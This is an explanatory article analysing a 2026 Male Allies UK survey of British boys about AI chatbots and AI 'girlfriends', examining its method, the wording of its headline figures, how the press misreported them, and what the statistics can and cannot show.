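# The Male Allies UK survey on boys and AI partners

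## The survey and the organisation behind it

Male Allies UK's *Boys and Bots* is a short 2026 report on how boys in the United Kingdom use and view AI chatbots. Its figures come from an online questionnaire that 1,018 boys aged 12 to 16 answered in January of that year. The best-known figure is that 20% of the boys know someone with an AI "girlfriend" or "boyfriend". From April 2026, news outlets in Britain, the United States and India repeated it, usually with the claim that 85% of boys have talked to a chatbot. According to the body of the report, that 85% also includes boys who only know someone who has.

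A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from vast amounts of it. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) classes ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI all as chatbots. A companion app is a chatbot service designed for a continuing personal relationship with a named character. Thinkuknow's *AI companion apps*, a British online-safety page, says that ChatGPT helps with questions and tasks, while a companion app offers friendship and emotional support, which can keep people coming back. An AI partner is a chatbot character that a user treats as a girlfriend or boyfriend. Companion apps offer such characters ready-made, but a general chatbot can also play this role. NDTV's *Gen Alpha Teens Are Preferring AI Girlfriends Over Real Ones* describes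 a man who set up ChatGPT's voice mode to flirt with him and later proposed to it.

### Male Allies UK

Lee Chambers, a business psychologist from Preston in Lancashire, founded Male Allies UK and is its chief executive. Jade Anderson is the co-founder and, according to Male Allies UK's *About us*, its head of marketing. The organisation works mainly with employers. It wants men to act as "allies" of women, which means using their influence at work to make the workplace more equal. Male Allies UK's *Engaging men in allyship and inclusion*, the home page, says that men lose nothing when women rise.

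The organisation launched with an event at Zoom's London offices in October 2024. It sells talks, masterclasses, workshops and consultancy, according to Lancashire Business View's *Male Allies UK launches at Zoom's London Headquarters* (2024). Male Allies UK's profile of Chambers, *Lee Chambers*, shows that he delivers the training himself, on a range of subjects that includes menopause awareness. Research is a sideline. Male Allies UK's *Research and resources* page offers the studies of boys and a report on what senior men at Britain's largest companies think about gender balance.

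Some press reports, such as IBTimes UK's *Teen Boys Ditch Real Girlfriends for AI Chatbots*, call Male Allies UK a charity. The official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for MALE ALLIES UK LTD*, lists it as a private limited company, incorporated on 17 August 2023. Its own press release, ABNewswire's *Male Allies UK prepares for full launch of their corporate services* (2024), describes a "social enterprise" whose profits from work with institutions will pay for work with boys in schools. Any UK business may call itself a social enterprise. Male Allies UK is not a community interest company, a special legal form for such businesses.

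The survey's publisher is a small firm that earns money from talks and workshops, and a striking result about boys is good publicity for it. Much of the polling that companies pay for also brings them publicity. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the survey's wording and method need checking, as with any other company's poll.

Parents prompted Chambers's move from offices to schoolboys. He writes that in eight years of interviews about working life, people kept bringing up their worries about boys' job prospects, the after-effects of the pandemic and the people boys followed online, so he decided to ask the boys themselves.

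### Voice of the Boys

Male Allies UK published *The Voice of the Boys* in October 2025. Over seven months of the 2024/25 school year, Chambers visited secondary schools in England, Scotland and Wales, 37 of them according to Health Tech World's *Teen boys using personalised AI for therapy, research finds*. The survey covered 1,032 boys, 890 from state schools and 142 from private ones, and the great majority were in England. Each boy filled in a paper survey of 21 multiple-choice questions, with a guidance sheet that explained some of the terms. A group conversation, which the organisation calls a "listening session", came afterwards so that it would not influence the boys' written answers.

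Male Allies UK acknowledges several limits of the survey. It included no boys from Northern Ireland, in pupil referral units (which teach children who cannot attend a mainstream school) or outside education, and it collected no demographic details from individuals. Media attention to boys also rose during those seven months, which may have influenced the answers. Male Allies UK also does not explain on its method page how the schools were chosen. The percentages describe the boys Chambers met, and it is uncertain how far they apply to other boys.

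Most of the survey was about other topics, such as places to meet, trust in politicians and the meaning of masculinity. No question was about AI partners, and only the last was about AI: "Would you be open to having an AI friend?" Of the boys, 13.3% answered yes, 31.5% maybe and 55.2% no. The question measured willingness, so a boy who already talked to a companion every night and a boy who merely liked the idea would both tick yes. The guidance sheet had entries for "trust" and "online world" but none for "AI friend", so each boy had to decide for himself whether ChatGPT counted.

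The chapter on the subject is nevertheless headed "Boys use AI for friendship, therapy, and romantic relationships". The evidence is comments from boys. One said he had "AI friends and girlfriends" who were there whenever he was bored. Another said an app made him feel less alone. A third did not use companions himself but knew of classmates who had stayed up all night talking to theirs. Male Allies UK adds that AI companions were "barely talked about" at the start of the school year and that it saw a 300% increase by the end. It gives no counts, and a fourfold rise from almost nothing could still be a handful of boys.

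Newspapers and websites emphasised the "maybe" answers over the larger number who said no. Claridge (2025), in *Teenage boys 'increasingly turning to AI friends and girlfriends'*, wrote that nearly a third of teenage boys were considering an AI friend, and IBTimes UK reported that over a third were interested. The organisation had itself described the boys in the "maybe" group as "open to the idea".

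### The 2026 questionnaire

These conversations prompted the second study. On its web page for the *Boys and Bots* survey, Male Allies UK says it had found that most adults use AI as a tool or a shortcut, while boys increasingly go to it for emotional support and relationships, and to view or make "nudification" material (fake nude pictures of real people). The organisation wanted to know more about how boys use chatbots.

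Research Without Barriers, a research company that follows the Market Research Society's code of conduct, put 11 questions to 1,018 boys online between 20 and 23 January 2026. Chambers did not tour schools this time. The boys came from 11 regions, now including Northern Ireland. *Boys and Bots* also contains quotations from boys, but gives no place or date for them. Unlike the 2025 report, it has no appendix with the questions and answer options.

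The same small organisation ran two studies of about a thousand boys each within a few months of each other, and they are easy to mix up. Mowbray (2026), in *The terrifying rise of schoolboys making AI girlfriends*, told Telegraph readers that the chatbot figures came from focus groups in 37 schools, where boys could speak freely among their peers. That is roughly the design of the 2025 study. The chatbot percentages come from answers to a short online form, but a reader of the article would imagine that a researcher was in the room and could ask a boy what he meant by "girlfriend".

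The report has no publication date, but outside evidence suggests that it came out in mid-April 2026. A copy of Male Allies UK's *Research and resources* page from 14 April does not mention the chatbot survey. Three days later Fortune reported the results in *Teen boys are choosing AI girlfriends over real ones* (Royle, 2026), and on 25 May Mowbray wrote that the report had come out the month before. The PDF on the organisation's website has a web address dated June 2026, so it is probably a later upload and perhaps a revised one. Royle reported that 58% of boys find an AI relationship easier because they can "control the conversation", and NDTV carried the same figure, but it is missing from the PDF. Journalists must have had either an earlier version or separate press material, and the report's subtitle, "Initial Findings", suggests that the organisation had more results than it published.

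The main results on chatbots and AI partners, in the wording of *Boys and Bots*, are these:

| Subject | Share | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with chatbots | 85% | In the heading: "have had a conversation with AI chatbots". In the text: "have used, or know someone who has used, an AI chatbot" |
| The same, at age 14 | 90% | "the peak" |
| Ease | 43% | Use chatbots because "the conversation feels easy" and they can ask things "without embarrassment" |
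| Speed | 41% | "value the instant nature of AI conversation" |
| Attention | 26% | Find the "attention and connection" they get from chatbots "better than their real life" |
| Preference over people | 36% (43% at age 16) | "prefer speaking to AI over friends and family at times" |
| AI partners | 20% | "knowing someone with an AI 'girlfriend' or 'boyfriend'" |
| Reasons for AI partners | 54% | "no expectations or pressure" |
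| | 50% | "value deciding when to engage" |
| | 49% | "easier than dating" |

The percentages for the three reasons at the bottom of the table add up to far more than 100%, so boys could evidently give more than one. Most of the report's other percentages concern sexualised images. Almost one in ten boys said they had used AI to make such images of friends.

### The conclusions that Male Allies UK draws

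Male Allies UK concludes that chatbots have become part of boys' everyday lives and have begun to replace people in them. Large minorities of boys say they value how chatbots answer at once and do not judge, and the organisation infers from this that boys use them as a substitute for emotionally hard conversations. It also takes the 36% who sometimes prefer AI to friends and family as evidence that many boys "are shifting away from real-world interactions", and lists "declining peer interaction and emerging dependency" among its closing takeaways.

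The figures do not support that last step. The questionnaire ran once, for four days, so it cannot measure a decline. The 2025 survey cannot serve as the earlier measurement, because a different group of boys answered a different question. The report also has no figure for the hours that boys spend with friends, and no measure of dependency. The remaining evidence is the boys' own testimony. One says that his former best friend talks to an AI companion after school and no longer joins the others on the Xbox. Another is afraid that if all of them start using chatbots they will have no friends. Such remarks are good evidence that some boys have seen a friend withdraw, but not of how many have.

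The organisation is more careful about AI partners. It writes that the ability to customise and control a character "appears to be a major driver" of their appeal, and that boys without real friendships or romances to balance this "could" find it harder to deal with people. In its 2025 report, Male Allies UK develops the argument more fully, asking what a boy learns if the only girl he talks to romantically is a character he designed, who hangs on his every word and cannot refuse him. The argument is that he gets no practice in hearing no, and so none in recognising another person's boundaries. It is based on how the apps work, and neither survey tested it.

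Male Allies UK reaches two further conclusions about why boys turn to chatbots. It believes that advertising draws in boys who were not looking for AI companions. Boys report seeing a lot of this advertising, including one who saw an advert on YouTube for a companion app called Candy AI, but the report gives no percentage for this. The organisation also suggests that AI may be filling a gap. Nearly half of the respondents think that its use is growing because other avenues have closed, such as adult websites, which now have an age limit of 18.

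Chambers has gone further in interviews. In remarks that NDTV took from HuffPost, he said the main problem with an AI relationship is that a boy builds no real connections during the time he spends on it. He told Mowbray about boys who had treated real people the way they treated chatbots, been rejected and lashed out, and said he feared the technology could lead to "violent misogyny". Mowbray writes that the research has "proved" this effect, but Chambers said only that "we have heard of situations" of this kind, which is hearsay about an unknown number of cases. In the same article, he says that parents are "in the dark on whether they are harmless or dangerous".

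His remedies are mostly old-fashioned. The 2025 report recommends youth clubs, sports and cadet places, with men volunteering to run them, so that boys have alternatives to their phones. It also calls for helping parents and teachers understand the technology, and for laws that make technology companies keep children safe.

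## How the 20% and 85% figures were worded and reported

### Two definitions of the 85%

The heading of *Boys and Bots* gives 85% as the share of boys who have talked to a chatbot, but the text also counts boys who only know someone who has. Both versions can be true only if every boy who knows a user has also used a chatbot himself. If, for example, 60% of the boys had used a chatbot and another 25% only knew someone who had, the 85% in the text would be correct, but the heading would be 25 points too high.

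The Male Allies UK website mostly repeats the longer wording. The list of key statistics on its survey page includes boys who only know a user, although the caption of the graphic above it, which shows ten smartphones, uses the heading's version. The summary on its research page also includes these boys, with the wording "either spoken to, or know someone who has spoken to".

The longer wording is probably closer to the question the boys answered. People shorten questions for headlines, and the organisation had no reason to add "or know someone who has", because those words weaken the finding. The mismatch looks more like carelessness than an attempt to mislead. Male Allies UK's 2025 report gives the share of boys who think school is not preparing them for the future as 65% in the key findings, 64% in the text and 64.4% in a chart. It also gives the boys' ages as 11 to 16 in the introduction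 and 12 to 16 in the method.

Male Allies UK has not published the share of boys who have used a chatbot themselves, but it reports that 43% use chatbots because the conversation feels easy. If that is a percentage of all the boys, between 43% and 85% of them have used one.

It is also unclear what the boys took "chatbot" to mean. When Male Allies UK reports that the figure reached nine in ten in the North West, it refers to "any form of AI chatbot (e.g. friend, girlfriend, therapist, character)". All four examples are companions of some kind. Under the longer wording, 15% of the boys had neither used a chatbot nor known anyone who had, which is hard to believe of British teenagers in 2026 if ChatGPT counted. Some boys may therefore have thought the question was only about companions. If so, the figure would be lower than a count of all chatbot use, but also more surprising.

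### From the report to the headlines

Much of the press coverage drew on earlier articles. Royle's Fortune article of 17 April is the earliest known, and IBTimes UK's *Teen Boys Turn to AI Girlfriends for 'Control'* credits it but misspells the magazine's name as "Fortunate". Mowbray's Telegraph article followed on 25 May. Jacobs's *Teenage boys can create their own 'dream girlfriend'* repeated its main claim the next day, and TBS Graduates' *Rise of AI 'girlfriends' among schoolboys raises concerns over safety, behaviour* summarised the article.

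The New York Post ran the story on 3 June. *Gen Alpha Boys Are Ditching Real Girls for AI Companions* (Fike, 2026), in Vice, cited the Post, as did *"현실 연애보다 AI가 편해"…10대 남학생 4명 중 1명, 챗봇 선호* (김, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. By 16 July, the Chinese gaming site 3DM had reported the figures in *英国要没下一代了！研究称近五分之一英国男孩拥有“AI女友”* (2026) ("Britain is about to have no next generation! Study says nearly a fifth of British boys have an 'AI girlfriend'").

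| Source | The 85% | The 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Male Allies UK | "have had a conversation" (heading); "have used, or know someone who has used" (text) | "knowing someone with an AI 'girlfriend' or 'boyfriend'" |
| Royle, 17 April | "have spoken to one" | Know a peer who is "dating" a chatbot |
| TBS Graduates, after the Telegraph | "have interacted with chatbots" | Are in a relationship with an AI companion or know someone who is |
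| Fike, 4 June | "have spoken to a chatbot" | Know a peer who is "actively" dating one |
| IBTimes UK | "have spoken to one themselves" | Know someone who is "dating" a chatbot |
| 3DM, 16 July | Use chatbots daily, as a habit | Have an AI girlfriend (headline); have one or know a peer who does (text) |

Journalists who wrote that 85% of boys have spoken to a chatbot were paraphrasing the report's heading, so any mistake began with Male Allies UK. IBTimes UK added "themselves", which rules out the longer wording. 3DM was wrong to report a daily habit, because *Boys and Bots* has no figure for how often boys use chatbots. That claim may come from the report's closing list, where Male Allies UK describes chatbot use as "embedded in daily life".

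Royle paraphrased the 20% fairly, with two small changes. Royle replaced "someone", who could be an older brother or a stranger from an online game, with "peer", which means a boy or girl of about the same age. Royle also put "dating" in quotation marks, so readers may take it for the survey's own word. In the published report it appears only among the reasons for having an AI partner ("easier than dating"), where it means dating people. UnHerd, a British comment site, narrowed the figure further, to boys who know of "a male contemporary" in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. *Boys and Bots* does not specify the person's sex.

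Two articles misreported boys who know someone with an AI partner as boys who have one. Landes's *Teen Boys Choose AI Girlfriends Over Real Relationships* states in its opening summary that 20% of British boys "actively 'date' AI chatbots", although its main text correctly states that they know peers who do. The 3DM headline makes the same error, and the article beneath it also contradicts it. Many people read only the headline or the summary, so they miss the correct wording further down.

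The Telegraph's version is harder to judge. As Jacobs relayed it, one boy in five is in a "romantic" relationship with an AI companion "or knows someone who is". This includes boys who have an AI partner themselves, whom the report does not mention. Mowbray may have misread the report, or may have described the survey question better than the report does. The longer wording of the 85% figure combines a boy's own use with that of people he knows, and Male Allies UK may have asked about AI partners in the same way. Mowbray interviewed Chambers, who could have explained the question's wording.

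Only the questionnaire could show whether Mowbray's account or the report's wording is correct, and Male Allies UK has not published it. If Mowbray is right, at most 20% of the boys in the survey have an AI partner. The report's wording sets no upper limit, because a boy can have an AI partner without knowing anyone else who has one.

### Headlines about preference

Several headlines said that boys were choosing AI partners over real ones. Royle's headline used the word "choosing", Fike's used "ditching", and NDTV extended the claim from British boys to "Gen Alpha teens", meaning young people of both sexes born since about 2010. Fortune's headline also warned that AI girlfriends "could make them unemployable". In Landes's headline, this became "It's Making Them Unemployable".

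Such a headline would need a figure for boys who have an AI partner and have given up on dating people because of it. Male Allies UK published none. Its closest results, both about chatbots in general, are the 26% who find the attention and connection they get from chatbots better than their real life, and the 36% who sometimes prefer speaking to AI over friends and family. 김 nevertheless wrote that more than one in four boys prefer the attention of an AI partner to relationships with real people, under a headline that one in four prefer chatbots.

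Male Allies UK described the 36% as boys who prefer AI "at times", but UnHerd wrote that over a third "preferred speaking to AI chatbots over their friends or family". Hypefresh's *Gen Alpha Boys Prefer AI Companions Over Human Relationships, Shocking Survey Reveals* also leaves out "at times". One boy in the report finds AI much easier than talking to his parents "about certain things". A boy who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing rash and goes to his friends for everything else could truthfully say that he prefers AI at times. Omitting the qualification implies that these boys generally prefer talking to a machine.

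### Details from the wrong study

Other outlets repeated the Telegraph's mistaken account of the method along with its figures. TBS Graduates wrote that the results came from "focus groups with more than 1,000 boys" in 37 schools, and 3DM repeated the number of schools. Hypefresh attributed the chatbot figures to the *Voice of the Boys* report and its listening sessions. It also gave the share of boys who had talked to a chatbot as 80%, a figure that appears in neither study.

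The 37 schools and the listening sessions were part of the 2025 study only. The chatbot survey's web page has download links for both reports, which makes them easier to confuse.

3DM also included a figure from the earlier survey among the later results. Directly after the 26%, and as part of the same point about escaping reality, it said that 53% of boys found the online world more interesting and meaningful than real life. That figure comes from the 2025 survey, in which Male Allies UK asked boys whether they found the real or the online world more rewarding, and 53% chose the online world. They had only these two options, so a boy who saw no difference still had to pick one. When the same boys were asked which world was more interesting, 54% chose the real one, the opposite of what 3DM wrote. They split almost evenly on which was more engaging.

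The 53% figure has little to do with AI partners. The guidance sheet for the boys defined the online world as social media, smartphone apps, virtual reality and online gaming, and did not mention AI. Many boys spend time with other people there. One told Chambers that gaming was how he stayed in touch with his friends from primary school. Some coverage of the 2025 report had already linked the figure to AI. Health Tech World placed it in the second sentence of an article about boys who turn to chatbots for therapy and romance, and said it raised concerns about their emotional development.

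### The missing 58%

Royle attributed the 58% figure for those who can "control the conversation" to the survey, but it is not in the published PDF. Several later articles repeat the figure, but that does not confirm it, because at least one took its story from Fortune.

The 58% figure most likely comes from a fourth answer to the question about reasons for AI partners, which Male Allies UK gave to journalists but left out of the PDF. Straight after the other three reasons (54%, 50% and 49%), Male Allies UK writes that the ability to "customise and control interactions appears to be a major driver". None of those three reasons is about customising a character or controlling a conversation, but an answer about control that 58% of boys had ticked would explain the sentence. Its absence from the PDF is odd, because it would have been the most popular of the four. Male Allies UK could easily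 clear this up by publishing the full results.

The 58% figure has also changed in meaning. Royle wrote that 58% find a relationship with AI easier, while Landes wrote that 58% "prefer these digital relationships". Landes's wording is an error, because someone can find one kind of relationship easier and still prefer another. It would also be strange if most boys preferred relationships with AI when only one in five knows anybody who has one.

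### The coverage of the 2025 report

The same thing had happened on a smaller scale six months earlier, with the question about an AI friend. Health Tech World reported that "just over a third" of boys would consider having one, and IBTimes UK gave a similar figure, but no combination of the answers gives that number. A little under a third of boys answered "maybe", and adding the 13% who said yes brings the total to 44.8%.

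Claridge's "nearly a third", in the Scottish magazine Holyrood, is closer. Like Male Allies UK, Claridge counts only the "maybe" group as open to the idea. Boys who said yes are surely open to it too, so a count of everyone willing to consider an AI friend should include both groups. The press understated the result on this point. "Just over a third" may have come from a press release or a rounding error, and the other outlet may have copied it.

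The headlines exaggerated the findings much more than the reporting of the figures did. Health Tech World's headline described teenage boys as "using personalised AI for therapy", but the survey measured only whether they would be open to an AI friend. IBTimes UK headlined its story "Teen Boys Ditch Real Girlfriends for AI Chatbots", but the survey had no question about real girlfriends.

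## Who answered, and what each percentage is a percentage of

A correctly quoted percentage can still mislead if it describes a smaller group than readers assume, or if the people who answered were unusual. The half page on method in *Boys and Bots* does not cover how Research Without Barriers found the boys, whether the company set targets for age or region, or whether it adjusted the results afterwards.

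The report also lists 20 cities, without explaining what the list means. If all the boys lived in those cities, the survey missed villages and small towns. The form may instead have asked each boy which city was nearest.

### How research companies find children

A quick online survey usually draws on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. According to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, these panels recruit through online advertising, email lists and self-enrolment. For a random sample, researchers instead pick people or addresses by chance from a list that covers the whole population, and nobody else can take part.

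Survey companies often reach children through their parents. OnePoll, a British research company, surveys children and teenagers through their parents' accounts, according to its client page, *Youth Research*. Research Without Barriers probably did something similar, because it follows the Market Research Society's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023), under which researchers must obtain and verify a responsible adult's permission before anyone under 16 takes part. The society's *Conducting data collection activities with children* (2024) says that an email from the parent is not enough on its own, but that a password may be enough if the parent already belongs to the panel. Boys of 16 don't need permission, so they may have joined the survey by a different route from younger boys.

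A parent's involvement can affect both who answers and what they answer. Under the society's guideline, researchers should fully explain sensitive subjects, such as sex and illegal activities, to the parent beforehand. If the company did this, parents who disliked the questions could have kept their sons out of the survey. The guideline also recommends that an adult stay on the premises while a child answers at home. A boy filling in the form on his mother's phone, with her in the next room, has good reason to hide things. Some parents may also have answered for their sons.

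Research companies use quotas and weighting to make a sample resemble the population. A quota is a target number for each kind of respondent, such as 200 boys of each age. After the responses are collected, weighting adjusts how much each one counts. If 16-year-olds are a fifth of boys in the population but only a tenth of the sample, the company can give each of them a weight of two, so that together they count for a fifth of the result.

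Both methods correct only for characteristics the company has measured, so a sample with the right number of boys from Wales can still include too many who spend every evening online.

A large sample does not solve this problem either. For *Children's Wellbeing Online*, a study for the British government, the research company Savanta asked parents of 10- to 15-year-olds whether the benefits of social media outweighed the risks for their child. Of 2,275 parents on its panel, 42% said they did. The government put the same question on its website for anyone to answer, and 11% of 19,810 parents said yes. The second group was almost nine times as large, but it consisted of parents who cared enough about the subject to seek out a government consultation.

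### Careless and joking answers

Some panel members click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tried to count these "bogus respondents" by asking 11,114 American adults four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said that they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said that they used a social media platform that does not exist. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

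People who gave their age as 18 to 29 were among the most likely to fail. According to Mercer, many of those who failed had probably lied about their age as well, since researchers are keen to find young people and claiming to be young qualifies someone for more surveys.

False answers distort results about rare behaviour the most, as Pew Research Center explains in an appendix to Mercer's study. Suppose 5% of respondents tick yes to everything. Something that 60% of the honest respondents do will then show up as 62%, which is close enough, but something that only 2% of them do will show up as about 7%, more than three times the true figure.

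This has already happened in Britain. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a YouGov panel survey in which monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had apparently risen, especially among the young, from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024 overall. The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, found no such increase. According to Pew Research Center, the share of churchgoing Christians among 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

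The society withdrew its report in March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the data. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov said it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly. It added that fraud has a bigger effect in hard-to-reach groups, because fewer genuine respondents are available.

Boys aged 12 to 16 are such a group. Mercer tested adults, so the 18% does not apply directly to a survey of children. But if the boys were recruited through their parents' accounts, an adult who wanted the reward could have invented a son.

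Real teenagers also give false answers for fun. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, then at the University of Illinois, called them "mischievous responders" in a 2014 article. According to AERA's *Addressing “Mischievous Responders” Would Increase Validity of Adolescent Research*, he found signs of them in widely used data sets. In a 2006 study described in the Wikipedia article *Mischievous responders*, researchers interviewed young people who had claimed in a survey to have an artificial limb, and found that 99% had made it up. A bored 13-year-old must be at least as tempted to give a false answer about AI girlfriends or fake nude pictures.

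Companies can screen out some of these answers. In Mercer's test, 7% of all respondents said yes to at least ten of fifteen ordinary yes-or-no questions, but only 1% of those who passed the trap questions did. Research Without Barriers may well have used such checks, but Male Allies UK does not mention any.

If 5% of the boys had said yes to everything, the share who know someone with an AI partner would fall from 20% to about 16% among the rest, still a sizeable minority. The share who said they had made sexual images of family members could fall from 5% to zero.

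Some boys will have lied in the other direction, by understating their use. In the report, one boy says of chatbots, "Nobody wants to admit to using them but almost everyone does." Shame and fear of being caught would make the figures too low, and the published results don't show which kind of lie was more common.

### Sampling error

A sample of a thousand boys would not match the population exactly, even if every boy answered honestly. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share written as a decimal and n is the number of people who answered. For 20% of 1,018 boys, this is 2.5 percentage points, so the true share would probably be between 17.5% and 22.5%. The real uncertainty is larger for an opt-in panel, because the formula doesn't include errors caused by who joins the panel or by dishonest answers.

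The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. Of the 16-year-olds, 43% sometimes prefer AI to friends and family, compared with 36% of all the boys, but Male Allies UK does not say how many 16-year-olds took part. If the boys were spread evenly across the five ages, about 204 were 16, and the margin on the 43% is about 7 points. The true figure could then be as high as 50% or as low as 36%, the same as the figure for all the boys.

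A fairer test compares the 16-year-olds with the younger boys, whose share is about 34%. The gap is roughly 9 points, slightly more than its margin of error of 7.5 points. That would be modest evidence of a real difference if the organisation had planned to compare only these two groups. But with five ages and 11 questions, a few gaps this large will appear by chance, and the gaps that stand out are the most likely to be reported. The 16-year-olds may also have answered more freely because they did not need a parent's permission.

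The highest regional figure for contact with chatbots, nine in ten in the North West, is even weaker evidence. If the sample was split evenly among the 11 regions, each had about 93 boys. Even if the true share were 85% in every region, the highest of the 11 figures would usually be around 90% by chance.

### Whose reasons?

The base of a percentage is the group of respondents it is calculated from. Surveys often put a follow-up question only to people who gave a certain answer to the previous one, so the base can be much smaller from one figure to the next. Male Allies UK never states the base for the three reasons boys gave for AI relationships, which range from 54% for "no expectations or pressure" to 49% for "easier than dating". It introduces them with the words "When drilling down into why", directly after reporting that 20% know someone with an AI partner.

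If the company asked all 1,018 boys, about 550 chose "no expectations or pressure". Most of them would know nobody with an AI partner and would be giving an opinion on why one might appeal to people.

If the survey asked only the 20%, the base is about 204 boys, and about 110 of them gave that answer. The boys would be guessing at the motives of someone they knew, unless the 20% also includes boys who have an AI partner themselves, as Mowbray's account implies. The margin of error would be about 7 points. The most popular of the three reasons would lead the least popular by only about ten boys, so their order would mean little.

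On either reading, few if any of the boys were explaining a relationship of their own. It would therefore be wrong to report that half of boys find an AI girlfriend easier than dating, although the report's phrase "49% of boys say it's easier than dating" is easy to read that way.

The results about chatbots in general may have the same problem. Male Allies UK says that 26% "of boys" find the attention and connection they get from chatbots better than their real life. The company may have asked only boys who had used a chatbot, since the others could hardly make that comparison. If 60% of the sample had used one, for example, the 26% would be about 16% of all boys surveyed.

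### The results on sexual images

Male Allies UK also asked about sexual images made with AI, and two of the results appear to contradict each other because the report doesn't give their bases. It says that 14% of boys have seen images from nudification apps, almost one in ten have made sexual images of friends, and 5% have made them of family members. It then says that the content "spreads quickly as 67% report seeing the images shared". On the survey's web page, Male Allies UK gives this figure as 67% "of boys".

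A boy who has seen an image being shared has presumably seen the image, so if only 14% of boys have seen such images, 67% cannot have seen them shared.

Most likely, the 67% is a share of the boys who had seen one. In that case the base is about 143 boys, and about 96 of them, or 9% of the whole sample, had seen the images shared. The web page would then be overstating the figure sevenfold.

Boys may instead have thought the first question was about pictures inside an app and the second was about any sexual AI image that reached them on their phones. In that case, two-thirds of boys would have seen such images circulating. That would be the most alarming result in the report, and it would be odd to mention it only in half a sentence.

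The figures for where boys make the images are just as hard to interpret. According to the report, 48% of boys say it happens at home alone and 47% say it happens at school. If these are percentages of all boys, about half claim to know where classmates make the pictures, although only 14% have ever seen one.

The number of boys who make the images also looks high compared with the number who see them. There should be far more viewers than makers, because a single picture can be shared with a whole year group. But if the boys who made images of friends used nudification apps, they would account for about two-thirds of everyone who had seen an image from one, since anyone who makes a picture also sees it. Some boys may have used other AI programs and so not counted their own pictures under the first question, and others may have been joking.

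Two other British surveys offer a rough check. In June 2024 Internet Matters (2024), a non-profit that works on children's online safety, commissioned a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents about nude deepfakes, another name for such fake pictures. It found that 13% of teenagers had some experience of them. Hello Rayo's *Internet charity in Bucks calls for Government to toughen up AI image-modifying* explains that this includes teenagers who had seen, made or shared one and those who only knew someone who had. Chay Quinn reported for LBC that in a survey the UK Safer Internet Centre published in February 2026, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual images of others.

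The 14% of boys who had seen such images is close to both results, although the surveys measured slightly different things. The "almost 1 in 10" who had made them is harder to believe, because Internet Matters reached 13% only by counting viewers, makers, sharers and their acquaintances together.

Part of the gap could be real, because the other two surveys included girls, who make such images less often, and AI image tools became easier to use between June 2024 and January 2026. Still, false answers most inflate the figures for rare and shocking behaviour, such as making sexual pictures of a friend, so the true share may well be lower.

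A result is clearer when its base is stated, as in this American survey. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, asked 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about sexual AI images. Nearly one in five had made one or knew someone who had. Common Sense Media reports that "among that group", nearly two-thirds said the images involved people they knew, so a reader can work out that this is about one in eight of all the teenagers surveyed.

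In the same survey, 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexual AI imagery, about three times the share in *Boys and Bots*. The American question was broader because it was not limited to the output of nudification apps. Without the exact wording of the British question, it is unclear how much of the difference this explains.

### What the industry code asks for

The Market Research Society requires its members to give enough information in a report for readers to judge whether the results are valid. Members must also take reasonable steps to collect answers that can be interpreted in only one way. When a client issues a news release, members should try to make sure that it includes the wording of any question it quotes, or says where to find it. If the client misreports the results, the member must withdraw permission for the member's name to be used with them and publish the technical details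 that correct the error.

*Boys and Bots* states that the research follows this code, but readers cannot judge results such as the 67% without knowing the question wording and which respondents each percentage is based on.

Other organisations publish much more about their surveys. Savanta prints the question, the base and the number of respondents under its charts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published full data tables for its *Children's Online Knowledge and Understanding Survey 2024*, which list the answers to each question and who was asked it. Even a few lines help. The research company Censuswide notes on *Freuds*, its page about a July 2026 poll of parents, that it drew the sample from its own panel, set no quotas and applied no weighting.

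None of the downloads on Male Allies UK's survey page contains data tables for the chatbot survey, and Research Without Barriers does not appear to have published any. Such tables almost certainly exist, because the percentages had to be calculated from the boys' answers. The code requires members to meet reasonable requests from anyone for the information needed to assess a published result. The wording of the survey's 11 questions and the number of boys who answered each would fit on one page.

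## What "knowing someone with an AI partner" can show

A single boy with an AI partner may have dozens of acquaintances, so far more boys can know someone with an AI partner than have one, just as most people know a twin although few are twins. Estimating how common AI partners are from the 20% would require knowing how many people each boy had in mind when he answered, and *Boys and Bots* does not report that.

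### From acquaintances to prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, and d the number of peers whose love life a boy would know about. Suppose for now that boys with AI partners are scattered at random, and that nobody hides anything or makes anything up. The chance that one particular peer has no AI partner is 1 − p. The chance that two peers both have none is (1 − p)², and for d peers it is (1 − p)^d. Every other boy knows at least one person with an AI partner, so:

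share who know someone = 1 − (1 − p)^d

If 2% of boys had an AI partner and each boy knew about ten peers, about 18% of boys (1 − 0.98^10) would know someone who had one, nine times the share who had one themselves.

Setting the result to 20% and solving for the prevalence gives p = 1 − 0.8^(1/d):

| Peers whose love life a boy would know about | Prevalence that produces 20% | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
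| 5 | 4.4% | 1 boy in 23 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1 in 45 |
| 30 | 0.74% | 1 in 135 |
| 100 | 0.22% | 1 in 450 |

The UK had 34.0 million males in mid-2025, according to *Population estimates for the UK, England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland* (Office for National Statistics, 2026). About 12% of the population is aged 10 to 19, so those aged 12 to 16 should make up about 6%, or roughly 2 million boys. If each boy knows ten peers, about 44,000 boys would have an AI partner; if each knows 30, about 15,000 would. If one boy in five had an AI partner, as the press claimed, the number would be 400,000.

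The highest prevalence in the table is about 20 times the lowest, and nobody has measured which row best fits British boys. A 13-year-old may know whether four close friends have AI partners, or think he knows this about his entire year group.

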